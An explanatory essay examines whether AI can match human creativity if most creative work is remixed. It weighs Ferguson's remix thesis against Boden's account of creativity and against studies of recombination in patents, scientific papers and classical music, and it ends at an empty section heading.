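# Can AI match human creativity if most creative work is remixed from earlier work?

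## The argument from remixing to machine creativity

Many artists, critics and scholars hold that people make creative work by copying, transforming and combining earlier work. The filmmaker Kirby Ferguson popularised this view, which this report calls the remix thesis, in the video series *Everything Is a Remix*. Generative models, the programs behind AI writing and pictures, also start from earlier work. They learn patterns from a very large number of examples, many of which people made, and then produce new items of the same kind. A natural inference is that if human creators recombine, meaning they make new things by joining or altering parts of existing ones, then a program that recombines could do whatever they do. This inference, the recombination argument, has three short premises, but its terms, especially "creativity", need defining first.

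### What counts as creative

People call persons, processes and products "creative", but most definitions start from the product, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). Under the standard definition in psychology, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters can be new and worthless. Kant made much the same point in 1790 when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense". Value is meant loosely here and includes usefulness, beauty and mere effectiveness. A swindler's accounting trick can be creative, which is why the philosopher Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose vocabulary much of the later literature uses, adds that it must also be surprising.

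As Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) point out in *Creativity Reconsidered*, the standard definition counts anything that generates new and valuable things as creative, whatever process it uses. Many philosophers find that too broad and require an agent who intends to make the thing. On their view, someone who knocks over pots of paint and by luck produces a beautiful canvas has not been creative.

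An idea can be new to its maker without being new to history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is new to the girl, and Boden thinks it would be churlish to deny that she had been imaginative. Similarly, calculus was new to both Newton and Leibniz, whichever of them had it first. Anything new to history must also be new to its maker, so Boden takes newness to the maker as the basic thing to explain.

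Boden's easier standard, that an idea be new to its maker, is almost as hard for a language model to meet as her other one. The girl gets credit for her image because she had not read the play, and we can often find out what a person has read by asking. Developers gather a model's training data (the examples from which it learns) from across the internet, where *Macbeth* is easy to find, so the same image from a model would probably be memorization, which means reproducing a training example exactly or almost exactly. Because a model has taken in a large share of the public written record, an idea that is new to it is close to being one that nobody has published.

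Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea arises. *Combinational* creativity (some papers write "combinatorial") makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds new possibilities within the existing rules of a style or field. English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, so Dickens could call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. August Kekulé, for example, dropped the assumption that all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, which allowed him to propose that benzene is a ring.

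Boden uses a road map to explain the difference between exploring and transforming. An explorer turns off the motorway and finds a village that was already on the map, while a transformer re-routes the motorway. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she concedes that there is no sharp line between the two. Any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that the old rules excluded, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or deep.

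When remix theorists speak of "transforming" a source, they mean altering the material, for example by slowing a drum loop or repainting a photograph, whereas Boden means altering the rules. A producer can slow drum loops without changing any of the genre's rules, so evidence that people (or programs) transform their sources doesn't show that they are creative in Boden's transformational sense.

### How the models learn and produce

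In an analogy from *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), someone finds a film script in which a person asks an AI assistant a question, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. They also have a machine that can sensibly predict the next word of any text. They feed it the script, add the word it predicts, and repeat with the longer script until the reply is complete.

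A language model produces text this way, but with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token (AlgoMaster, *How LLMs Generate Text*). It doesn't have to pick the most likely one, so the same request can lead to different texts.

The model learns to make these predictions through training. It is a network of simple units, and each connection between them has an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The text itself supplies the right answer, as IEEE's *Large language models* notes, so nobody has to label it. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights encode patterns at many levels,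 from spelling to style. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, a model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry in English can recognise new poems in that style and also write them.

After a model learns to imitate earlier work, developers use post-training to reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that turn out to be correct. They also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. A current model's abilities begin with imitation, but further training pushes it toward outputs that a person or an automatic check has already judged to be good. Defenders and critics of the recombination argument both tend to leave this out and describe a model as something that has only ever imitated.

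Most people know the other main kind of generative model, the diffusion model, from image generators. It makes a picture by removing noise, a process that Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) likens to ink spreading through water, run in reverse. During training, software gradually adds random noise to each picture until only static remains, and a network learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from static and removes noise step by step, guided by the user's written request. In *Quanta*'s example, the image generator DALL·E 2 produced pictures of "goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach" on request. Its training data would have included goldfish, beaches and Coca-Cola, but very probably no picture with all three together.

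Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that a model that learned from a finite set of pictures to remove noise perfectly could only reproduce those pictures, so any originality must come from not fully meeting its training goal. The fairly simple image models they studied miss this goal in a systematic way, and their new pictures are mosaics of small patches from different training pictures. Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, traces the novelty to a smoothing effect in what the network learns, which leads it to fill in the gaps between training examples. Both accounts describe recombination in a fairly literal sense.

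### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs:

1. People make creative work by copying, transforming and combining earlier work.
2. Generative models can copy, transform and combine earlier work.
3. Human creativity needs nothing else that generative models lack.

Therefore generative models can match human creativity.

Premise 2 used to look like the weak one. In 2009 Boden judged that combining ideas, the easiest of her three kinds of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers. A program could pair stored ideas endlessly, but no program had the knowledge that lets a person see that sleep and knitting both mend something, and reject the thousands of pairings that have no point. Her best example of a machine that combined ideas was JAPE, which used templates to make punning riddles (a strange market is a "bizarre bazaar").

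*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called KOMBINE and reports results for 35 language models, some as recent as GPT-6 Astra. Test-takers are given two things with no known relation and must find a surprising link between them, then propose an invention. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model answered that each has a covering that hosts small creatures, barnacles on the whale and dust mites on the mattress. Because a vacuum cleaner removes dust mites, the model proposed a drone that grooms whales. Seventy-five people took the same tests and scored below nearly every model.

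Language models can also change the rules of a problem when instructed to. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into three search procedures for a language model. One borrows a mechanism from a distant field, another varies an existing solution within fixed rules, and a third alters the assumptions that decide what counts as a solution. The rule-altering procedure did best on two loosely constrained design problems, traffic control on a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff. Dropping an assumption about a bridge on instruction is a much smaller achievement than Kekulé's, but it shows that these programs can perform the operation itself.

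Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 3, and about a shift from "most" to "all" that premise 1 makes easy. The remix thesis has a modest reading, that most creative work is recombination, and a total reading, that all of it is recombination and nothing more. Examples of borrowing, however many, support only the modest reading. The conclusion that nothing in human creativity is beyond AI needs the total reading, or else a separate argument that models can supply whatever isn't recombination.

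Even if only a small part of creative work is not remixed, that part may matter more than the rest. Boden holds that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart, or Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring conceptual spaces that their own rare moments of transformation had opened. Those moments account for very few of the works produced or hours spent. Yet Kekulé's benzene ring opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which occupied other chemists for many years. A model that could do everything in chemistry except make a discovery like Kekulé's would match nearly all of the field's creative work, but it would depend on someone else to open the areas it worked in.

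Some critics of premise 3 say that creativity needs something beyond remixing, such as new rules, lived experience, or the taste to choose among combinations. To refute the premise, they have to show both that human creativity does need it and that models lack it. Arguments on this subject often establish the first claim but assume the second.

Even if the recombination argument fails, its conclusion could still be true, because machines may reach new ideas in ways other than reworking what people have made. The Go program AlphaGo learned first from 160,000 games by professional players and then from some 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. Commentators found its style starkly unconventional, and Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, said its play had shown that much human play was less creative than people supposed. Go is a special case because the final score settles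 which moves were good, and no such score exists for a novel. But the example shows that rejecting the remix thesis is not enough to prove that AI must fall short of human creativity.

### What it would be to "match"

The conclusion is also ambiguous. In one sense, AI matches human creativity if it can produce *a single work as good as a person's*, such as a poem, a picture or a proof. Blind comparisons, in which judges don't know who or what made the work, are relevant to this sense, as are the scores from KOMBINE and AI results in mathematics. Whether AI meets this standard depends largely on which person it is compared with. Boden repeats the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", the habit of calling AI a failure because it can't reach heights that most people can't reach either. The warning is fair, but outperforming 75 test-takers doesn't show that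 AI can match Shakespeare. The recombination argument also supports this sense less well than it appears to. A weekend painter and Picasso both recombine earlier work, but nobody concludes from this that the weekend painter can match Picasso. For the argument to work, premise 3 has to cover skill as well as the kinds of operation that creators perform.

In a stronger sense, matching human creativity means producing *a body of work as varied and influential as a culture's*. A model that wrote a thousand excellent stories with the same plot would do well on any test of single works but badly on this one. Variety can be judged by measuring homogeneity, the similarity of works to one another across a large set. Influence depends on whether other makers take up what AI produces, which can only be known over time. KOMBINE provides an early measurement of homogeneity. It found that one in five of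 the models' inventions for a given item reused two or more properties that another model had also invented, and that reuse was 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company. To judge how bad that is, we would need to know how often people repeat one another. There is some reason to expect people to vary more, since a culture has millions of makers, each with a different and rather small stock of reading and experience, while a handful of leading models learn from much the same internet.

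Finally, "match" can mean *use the same kind of process*, which is almost all that some critics care about. In *Review of the “Hard Problem” of AI*, the psychologist Mark Runco, co-author of a much-cited paper on the standard definition of creativity, rejects claims of AI creativity largely because of the processes that people use when they create, and he does not treat the quality of the output as decisive. Boden describes people who would withhold the word "creative" from a computer even if its music were as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. Blind comparisons cannot change the minds of people who hold this view, but studies of what goes on inside image and language models might, together with psychological work on how people get ideas and the philosophical dispute over agency. In this sense of "match", the recombination argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it already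 assumes in premises 1 and 2 that people and models do the same things to earlier work. KOMBINE gives one small reason to doubt that they do. Both groups did worst at blending two things into a single new concept, but people did better at analogies than at chains of association, and models did better at the chains.

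## What remix theory says

The idea behind the remix thesis dates back to at least 1769, when the painter Joshua Reynolds, first president of the Royal Academy in London, told its students that invention is "little more than a new combination" of images already in the memory. (David Hume had earlier said much the same about the imagination in general.) Reynolds meant this as practical advice. He argued that painters who don't know their predecessors' work will keep rediscovering what others found long ago, so the surest way to become original is to study a great deal of good work.

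Reynolds had little respect for plain copying, though. He said a student who copies a whole picture imitates without selecting, and would learn more by painting a rival picture on the same subject and comparing the two. He also expected painters to collect material in the streets and fields, for example by watching the faces of people feeling strong emotion, and to combine it with what they saw in galleries. The remix thesis is only about earlier *work*, so it is narrower than his claim and harder to defend.

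Mark Twain was less cautious in his *Letter to Helen Keller* (1903), where he wrote that ninety-nine parts of everything the intellect produces are plagiarism. He thought authors add only a "little discoloration" from their own character and temperament, which shows in their phrasing. Keller, a deaf and blind writer, had been accused of plagiarism as a child because her story "The Frost King" was strikingly similar to Margaret Canby's "Frost Fairies". An investigation acquitted her, according to The Marginalian's *All Ideas Are Second-Hand* (2012), but the charge still enraged Twain more than a decade later.

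Twain thought that people borrow ideas far more freely than wording. He wrote that an adult's memory is so crowded that it can hardly hold even fifty words of someone else's story long enough to pass them off unknowingly, though a child's might. How much an author seems to have borrowed therefore depends on the size of the parts we compare. Twain's fifty-word limit is also based on human memory, so it may not apply to a machine.

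In *The Ecstasy of Influence*, the novelist Jonathan Lethem (2007) argued that appropriation is part of every kind of art, and he made the argument largely out of other people's sentences. A key at the end lists the sources. Lethem describes his long search for a passage by John Donne, for example, but he admits that he never made the search, and the story comes from a book by Jonathan Rosen. He also includes Twain's letter to Keller without quotation marks.

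The key also shows that Lethem revised nearly every sentence he took, and he had to choose the passages and arrange them into an argument. His opening example also shows both a resemblance to earlier work and an original contribution. In 1916, forty years before Vladimir Nabokov's Lolita, Heinz von Lichberg published a story about a middle-aged lodger who becomes obsessed with Lolita, the young daughter of the house. Yet Lethem concedes, in words borrowed from the critic Michael Maar, that nobody could deduce Nabokov's novel from the story.

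A blog post from the same year, *Jonathan Letham, on Influence* (2007), objects that Lethem ignores how violated people feel when they discover that a book isn't what it claimed to be. This complaint is more about deception than borrowing, and Lethem's key removes the deception. Still, the objection shows that readers care where a work came from as well as how good it is.

In *Remix*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2008) uses the word "remix" more narrowly, to mean collage that gets its meaning from references to its sources. In a video he admires, the editor Söderberg cut footage of George W. Bush and Tony Blair so that they seem to sing the love duet "Endless Love" to each other. The joke depends on the viewer knowing that these are the real Bush and Blair, so it would not have worked with actors. Most AI pictures are not remixes in this sense, because the viewer usually can't tell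 which earlier pictures went into them and would gain little by finding out.

### Samples, citations and originals

Eduardo Navas, who has co-edited several academic collections on remix, starts from what DJs and record producers do. *Remix Defined*, on his website Remix Theory, distinguishes three basic kinds of musical remix. An *extended* remix lengthens a song for dancing, as Walter Gibbons did in 1976 when he stretched Double Exposure's "Ten Percent" to ten minutes. A *selective* remix adds and removes material but keeps the essence of the song, like Coldcut's 1987 version of "Paid in Full" by Eric B. & Rakim. A *reflexive* remix is presented as a work in its own right, though its source is still recognisable, like *No Protection*, the producer Mad Professor's remix of Massive Attack's album *Protection*. Navas later added the *regenerative* remix, whose material keeps changing, as Wikipedia's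 entries do.

Navas holds that the culture must be able to recognise the source of a remix, even if individual listeners miss it. Otherwise the material passes for something new, which he considers plagiarism.

All of this depends on sampling, which means taking a piece of a recording. In *Rise of Metacreativity*, a web page that gathers several of his writings, Navas explains why by comparing a medley with a megamix. A band that plays a medley refers to earlier songs, and the audience may not notice. A DJ who builds a megamix uses the recordings themselves, so a lawyer can prove where a sample came from by playing it next to its source. Only the megamix is a remix in the strict sense. Navas calls the looser kind of borrowing "cultural citation", but he thinks it follows the same principles, and that people had long borrowed one another's ideas and phrases this way before sampling made it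 obvious.

The remix thesis is plausible because of the strict sense of "remix", but it needs the loose sense to cover most creative work. Nobody doubts that *No Protection* consists largely of altered pieces of *Protection*. Calling a novel a remix because its plot resembles earlier plots is a much weaker claim, and how much weaker depends on how close the resemblance has to be.

Generative models don't fit either sense neatly. The image models that Kamb and Ganguli studied built new pictures out of patches from their training pictures. This is close to sampling, except that no viewer could recognise the patches. A language model that writes in a familiar style is more like the band with its medley. Navas prefers to call creative work with AI *metacreativity*, meaning that people delegate some of the workmanship to automation.

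In *Of Remixology* (2016), the philosopher David Gunkel argues against the assumption that an original is worth more than a copy. Both sides of the remix debate share this assumption, since critics condemn remix as derivative and defenders reply that remixers are original. The ranking goes back to Plato, who considered a painted bed a poor imitation of a carpenter's bed, which itself imitated the ideal bed. Gunkel would drop the ranking and judge works by other standards.

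If Gunkel is right, critics who say AI only makes derivative work must explain what is wrong with being derivative, and defenders of AI can't win the argument by showing that its output is original. His proposal is also hard to reconcile with the standard definition of creativity, which requires novelty.

### Copy, transform, combine

The best-known form of the thesis is Ferguson's. In *Everything is a Remix Complete Transcript, 2023 Version*, the text of his remade series, Ferguson (2023) says that people create with three simple tools. They *copy*, which is how they learn the language of a field. They *transform* what they have copied by making variations on it, often through long tinkering. And they *combine* the results, which he thinks produces the greatest breakthroughs. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined components that had almost all existed for centuries.

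One of his examples is Daft Punk's dance hit "One More Time", which samples a song by Eddie Johns. The duo took three short parts of the song (copy) and slowed them down (transform). They then arranged the parts into a pattern that loops throughout the track and added new vocals and drums (combine).

According to Ferguson, Daft Punk made Johns's song their own "by just chopping it up, stretching it, and rearranging the parts". The word "just" understates how many choices they had. Even if they only had to decide the order, three parts can fill the first twelve places in 3¹², or 531,441, ways. Copying, transforming and combining could produce any of these, and presumably most would have made a worse record. The three operations describe how Daft Punk got from the old song to the new one, but they don't explain how the duo knew which version to keep.

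Ferguson's comparison with evolution has the same gap. In the original version of the series, he likened ideas to genes, which copy themselves, mutate and combine, and added that the best-adapted forms of life prospered. But he then summed up evolution as copying, transforming and combining, which leaves out natural selection, the part of the theory that explains why the results work so well.

### What the theory was for

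The gap mattered less for remix theorists' purposes. Ferguson wanted to dispel the belief that new ideas come out of nowhere to a few geniuses. He also wanted looser copyright. He argued that the law treats ideas as property with distinct boundaries, although ideas grow out of one another, and that people tend to excuse their own copying while resenting everyone else's. Disney based *Snow White* and *Pinocchio* on stories in the public domain, then lobbied for longer copyright when its own early films were about to lose protection. In 2005 Bridgeport Music won an influential ruling over a virtually unrecognisable two-second sample.

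Lessig makes similar complaints. The album *Night Ripper*, by the one-man band Girl Talk, mixes between 200 and 250 samples from 167 artists, all without permission, and Apple removed it from its music store. Lessig calls such musicians collateral damage in a war against file sharing. But he doesn't want to abolish copyright, which he considers justified wherever people would create less without it. Even Lethem, who renames copyright "usemonopoly", asks his readers not to pirate his editions.

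Showing that admired works borrow heavily from earlier ones is enough to argue for more generous laws. A judge who sees how much Disney borrowed may be more lenient with the next borrower. However, examples chosen to show how much works borrow are poor evidence about how much those works add.

Remix theorists recognize that some remixes are bad. Lessig says there is good and bad remix just as there is good and bad writing, and Ferguson says there are many bad ways to copy. Remix theorists also allow that a remix can be new. Ferguson finds no single original element in the film *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse*, but he calls the sum of its elements original.

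According to remix theory, whatever is creative is a remix. The most important limit of this thesis for AI is that it doesn't imply that whatever remixes is creative, just as the fact that all novels consist of sentences doesn't make everyone who writes sentences a novelist. The recombination argument depends on both claims, but the second comes from premise 3, which remix theory doesn't support.

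### Ferguson's verdict on AI

In the last part of the 2023 series, Ferguson considers whether image generators are guilty of crimes against creativity. He says the models studied countless pictures without permission, emulated them and made their own versions, "just like you". He divides the process into three steps. He considers the first, collecting pictures from the internet, ethical because search engines do it too, and he also considers the last, making a new picture from a written request, ethical. He finds it hard to judge the middle step, in which the model learns by adding noise to pictures and removing it. A generated picture that reproduces a stock-photo watermark looks like a copy, but the model copies so badly that it may have made something new.

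Ferguson guesses that courts will accept this as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. He argues that no artist entirely owns work that draws on so many others, and he finds the generators not guilty. But training a model on an individual artist's work seems wrong to him, and he thinks everyone should be able to opt out.

He is much less generous about AI's creativity. He says AI will not dominate creative work because it doesn't innovate. It is "derivative by design" and "inventive by chance". In his view, computers can now create but are not creative, because creativity takes some awareness of what one is doing, and AIs know nothing about the images and words they generate. They also don't know what it is like to fall in love, become a parent or face death, which is what he thinks art is about. Whenever AI art is more than pleasing to look at, he credits a person.

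"Derivative by design" can't support this verdict, because Ferguson has just spent three episodes arguing that all creative work is derivative. "Inventive by chance" is also weak support, because he describes human transformation as tinkering that may eventually succeed. His example in the original series was Thomas Edison, who tried 6,000 materials for the filament of a light bulb. If Edison's trial and error counts as creative, Ferguson needs some other reason to discount a program's. His flat statement that AIs don't innovate was also already hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's play in 2016.

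That leaves awareness and a life to express, which are not among the three operations. Ferguson opens the series by saying that people can remix without skills or good judgement, so he appears to have added a fourth ingredient without saying so. A defender could reply that he calls the operations "tools of thought", and that tools need a user, so he was assuming a thinking person all along. But then the three operations describe only a creator's method and are not a full account of creativity. On either reading, the best-known advocate of premise 1 rejects premise 3.

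Ferguson's appeal to life is also ambiguous. Growing up or losing a parent might give an artist *material* that no earlier work contains. If so, the total reading of the remix thesis is false, because some of what goes into art isn't earlier work. Reynolds would probably have agreed, since he sent his painters out to watch faces. Or these experiences might give the artist a *reason* to make the work, which could still be made entirely of borrowed parts. Ferguson's remark that art is the voice of a person suggests the second reading. On that reading, an AI could match human work in every way an audience can detect and still not be creative. However, Ferguson treats it as obvious that the models know nothing and gives no argument for it.

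By 2025 Ferguson was more interested in what people could do with AI. That August he showed a new video, *Infinite Remix*, at a meeting of the Near Future Laboratory. Bleecker (2025) turned the meeting into a podcast, *Episode 101*. The video's description, in *AI Is Remixing Everything We've Ever Made*, says that people uploaded everything and AI is now remixing it. It also says the video covers the backlash over AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. According to duncan.dev's *What should we make when we can make anything?*, Ferguson ends by looking forward to collaboration between humans and machines. In *The Ghibli Moment*, Ferguson (2025) says that creativity can become faster and weirder as long as the human voice stays at the centre. The same page advertises his courses on using AI, so he now has a commercial interest in that view, though this doesn't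 make it wrong.

In a Riskgaming podcast that November, *Collaborating with the entire history of human expression*, Ferguson said that AI "is a remix, of course" and that it mirrors how people create, but that some of the "human imagination magic" is missing. In his 2023 series, he had said that creativity isn't magic. It would be unfair to make too much of a phrase from a conversation, but "magic" is a vaguer answer than "awareness", and nobody could test a model for it.

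Ferguson also said that when he works with AI, he thinks of himself as collaborating with everyone whose work it learned from, not with a machine. In *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Advait Sarkar (2023) restates his earlier objection to the phrase "human-AI collaboration", arguing that the true collaborators are the people who provided the training data. This way of assigning credit gives little to the model, but it would also give little to most human authors, as Twain accepted when he attributed every great speech to ten thousand men.

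### Remix or slop

Some writers apply the theory to AI with fewer reservations. *Our Inability To Recognize That Remixing Art Is Transformative*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, traces the dispute over AI art to copyright law's failure to accept sampling. It argues that artists would not now be looking to copyright to protect them from AI if society had accepted decades ago that hip-hop producers were making new art from old records. The article quotes the musicologist Toni Aittoniemi, who would credit both original artists and those who remix their work, provided the transformation adds value. Aittoniemi's example is a DJ who plays just the tracks a listener needed to hear on a particular night. Because the DJ is a person choosing tracks, the example is a better defence of people who make art with AI than of the idea that the AI is an artist.

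The AI researcher Kate Crawford is far more hostile. According to the University of Cape Town's *Generative AI* (2026), she compares "slop" (AI material churned out in bulk, such as the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures on Facebook) to mass-produced food with little nourishment in her essay *Eating the Future*. She objects to the scale and power of companies that take in the world's culture without consent and return it in such quantities that people's imaginations may go hungry, but she doesn't dispute that culture is derivative.

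Ferguson's three operations can't settle this disagreement, because they apply equally to one remix and to a billion. Navas does have a term for weak remixes, though. On his website Remix Theory, he calls a mashup *regressive* if it simply points back to the greatness of the songs it uses. He takes the term from the philosopher Theodor Adorno's criticism of easily understood mass entertainment. People made many regressive mashups before generative AI existed, so poor quality alone doesn't distinguish AI's remixes from human ones.

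The difference in effort is clearer. Lessig describes fans who edit Japanese cartoons to music and spend fifty to four hundred hours on each video, whereas a generator can produce a clip in minutes. He valued those hours in themselves. The fans learned to edit and formed a community, and he thought showing one another their work was worthwhile even when the videos were not. Much of that benefit disappears if a model makes the video, even if the result is good.

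Other critics of AI don't base their case on creativity. *Recombinatory Hallucinations*, in the film magazine Reverse Shot, dismisses appeals to some ineffable human quality in art as sentimental. It objects instead that AI video promises an infinite supply of material under a corporation's central control, an objection that would grow stronger if the videos got better.

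## How much human work is recombination

Remix theorists argue mostly from examples they chose to show borrowing. A better test of premise 1 is to measure borrowing in a large set of works that weren't chosen to show it. Researchers have done this for patents, scientific papers, music and prose. They find a great deal of reuse, but how much they find depends on the *grain*, the size of the parts they compare.

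### Hit films

Ferguson looked at the ten biggest box-office hits of each year from 2012 to 2021 and found that 92 of the 100 were sequels, remakes or adaptations. In four of those years, all ten were.

Although this is good evidence about what sells, it is weak evidence about creativity because it leaves out every film that missed the top ten. Studios could have released hundreds of original films that few people paid to see, and the figure would still be 92. Familiarity seems to help pop songs succeed too. *Novelty and Cultural Evolution in Modern Popular Music* (O'Toole and Horvát, 2022) found that successful songs show "optimal differentiation", which roughly means they differ from other songs, but not too much.

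Ferguson's categories are also based on where a film's story came from, not on how much the film added to it. *Into the Spider-Verse* counts as an adaptation, even though he considers it original as a whole. *Hamlet* would count as a remake, since Shakespeare took the story from earlier versions.

### Patents

The US Patent Office sorts inventions using about 161,000 technology codes. One code covers measuring devices that use superconductors at temperatures above 30 kelvin. Examiners give each patent the codes that describe what is new about it, so a patent with several codes records a combination of technologies.

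Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, used these codes to study US patents from 1790 to 2010. Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a combination of codes that had not appeared before, and about 40% reused an old one. This ratio hardly changed in nearly two hundred years, but new codes became much rarer after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky also found a very limited role for original technologies. Their study is not an independent check, because Lobo and Strumsky worked on both studies and both use the same codes.

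Patent codes make invention look more like recombination than it is. Before anyone could build a measuring device around a superconductor at 30 kelvin, someone had to discover that superconductors can work at that temperature. Once the Patent Office has a code for that discovery, the discovery counts as one more existing part. When examiners decide a new code is needed, they also apply it to older patents that used the same technology. This may move the code's first appearance back by decades and make recent inventions look less original.

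Even so, the study shows that inventors are very selective about what they combine. The codes allow about 13 billion pairs and far more sets of three or four, and inventors have used only a tiny fraction of these combinations. Some of the rest would be useless (the paper's example is a toothbrush that makes espresso). Inventors also return to the same combinations far more often than they would if they picked codes at random. The patent records don't show how inventors choose, and Youn and colleagues say their results don't show how good the inventions are.

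If invention is recombination, it might be predictable. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats forecasting as working out which existing technologies will be combined next. But correctly predicting that two technology codes will soon appear on the same patent isn't the same as inventing something. Someone in 1900 who had no idea how to control an aeroplane could still have predicted that engines and wings would be combined. The Wright brothers' patent was for a method of control.

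### Scientific papers

Scientists list their sources, which makes borrowing easier to trace. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) studied 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals cited in the same paper, it compared how often scientists cited the two together with how often they would if the citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* much less often.

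Most papers were very conventional. In the 1980s and 1990s, fewer than 4% had a typical pairing (the median of all their pairs) that was rarer than chance. The researchers counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited eight years after publication. Papers with highly conventional typical pairings and a few unusual ones became hits 9.11% of the time, compared with 5.82% for papers that were conventional throughout and 5.33% for papers that had unusual pairings but less conventional typical ones. Papers with neither feature became hits 2.05% of the time.

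The most cited scientific papers tend to combine a lot of familiar material with a little that is unexpected, much as Ferguson would predict. However, a paper's references may reflect how scientists present an idea more than how they got it. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation in the *Principia*, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. Their method might have made him look more conventional than he was.

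Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, dispute the idea that unusual combinations lead to breakthroughs. They argue that a breakthrough replaces an older idea, and they measure this with the *disruption index*. Suppose that *a* later papers cite a given paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the references. The paper's score is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

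If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite only its references, and 20 cite both, the score is 0.4. A high score means that later papers mostly cite the new paper without citing the older work.

Across 41 million papers, those that cited more unusual pairs of journals tended to have lower disruption scores. Li and colleagues found this pattern in every broad field, period and team size they examined. They also found it in 2,461 works that existed in two versions, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the later version cited a more unusual mix of journals, its disruption score tended to be lower. They explain this with an imaginary "microwave TV", which would be new but would replace neither the microwave nor the television.

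Their main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which helped to found computer science. Its seven references are all to mainstream mathematics and logic, so it counts as conventional by the journal-pair measure. The researchers also looked at the ten breakthrough papers that twenty scientists had nominated most often. Four of the nine papers they could score on journal pairs were conventional. All ten had high disruption scores, but this is less impressive because the researchers had asked the scientists to name "disruptive" papers.

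These results challenge the view that breakthroughs come from joining distant fields more than they challenge the remix thesis, because both studies measure only how far apart a paper's sources are. A scientist can also combine ideas from a single field, or take one from outside the literature. Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a list of references would not show that. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination.

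Combining distant ideas may be a gamble. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Fleming found in 2001 that patents with newer combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citations varied more. Li and colleagues describe a similar finding by Taylor and Greve, who studied 4,485 American comic books and found that mixing more genres went with more variable market value. If this is right, an AI that produced more and stranger combinations would mostly produce more failures, and its occasional successes would be of little use unless it or a person could recognise them.

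### Music

Composers don't list their sources, so researchers compare the notes. *Quantifying Novelty and Influence, and the Patterns of Paradigm Shifts* (Park, Nam and Park, 2019) analysed 900 piano works by 19 composers from Bach and Handel to Ravel. The researchers divided each work into groups of notes played at the same time and recorded every step from one group to the next. A work counts as novel if its steps are rare in earlier works. Its novelty score is the average of log(1/*p*) over all its steps, where *p* is the probability of a step given the earlier music. With logarithms to base 10, a step with a probability of one in a hundred scores 2, and one with a probability of one in ten thousand scores 4.

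The Classical period, which includes Haydn and Mozart, scored lowest for novelty, and Beethoven ranked in the lower half of composers. Yet Beethoven was extremely influential by the study's measure, which tracks how much later works share a composer's steps. Handel was also less novel than Bach but had more influence on Classical and Romantic composers.

Park and colleagues also compared composers with their own earlier work, which quantifies Boden's distinction between what is new to the maker and what is new to history. Muzio Clementi departed from his earlier work about as much as Beethoven did from his, but much of what was new for Clementi was already common in other composers' music.

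*Quantifying the evolution of harmony and novelty in western classical music* (González-Espinoza and Plotkin, 2023) used larger parts. Its program estimated the key of each bar in 5,374 dated scores and measured how well the key changes in all earlier pieces predicted those in a new one. Novelty fell early in the Classical period and rose steeply towards the end of the period. The program is fairly rough, since it agreed with musicologists on about 68% of the bars in Beethoven's string quartets. Both studies took scores from the same online archive, so their agreement about the conventional start of the Classical period is weaker evidence than if they had used separate collections.

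Beethoven's low score could mean that he was mainly a gifted recombiner, or that the researchers measured the wrong thing. Their method ignores rhythm and tempo. They also note that the most significant innovation in the piano music of the Classical period is often said to be sonata form, the plan of a whole movement, which may have little to do with steps between chords. A composer can build a highly original movement from ordinary steps.

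### Simultaneous discovery

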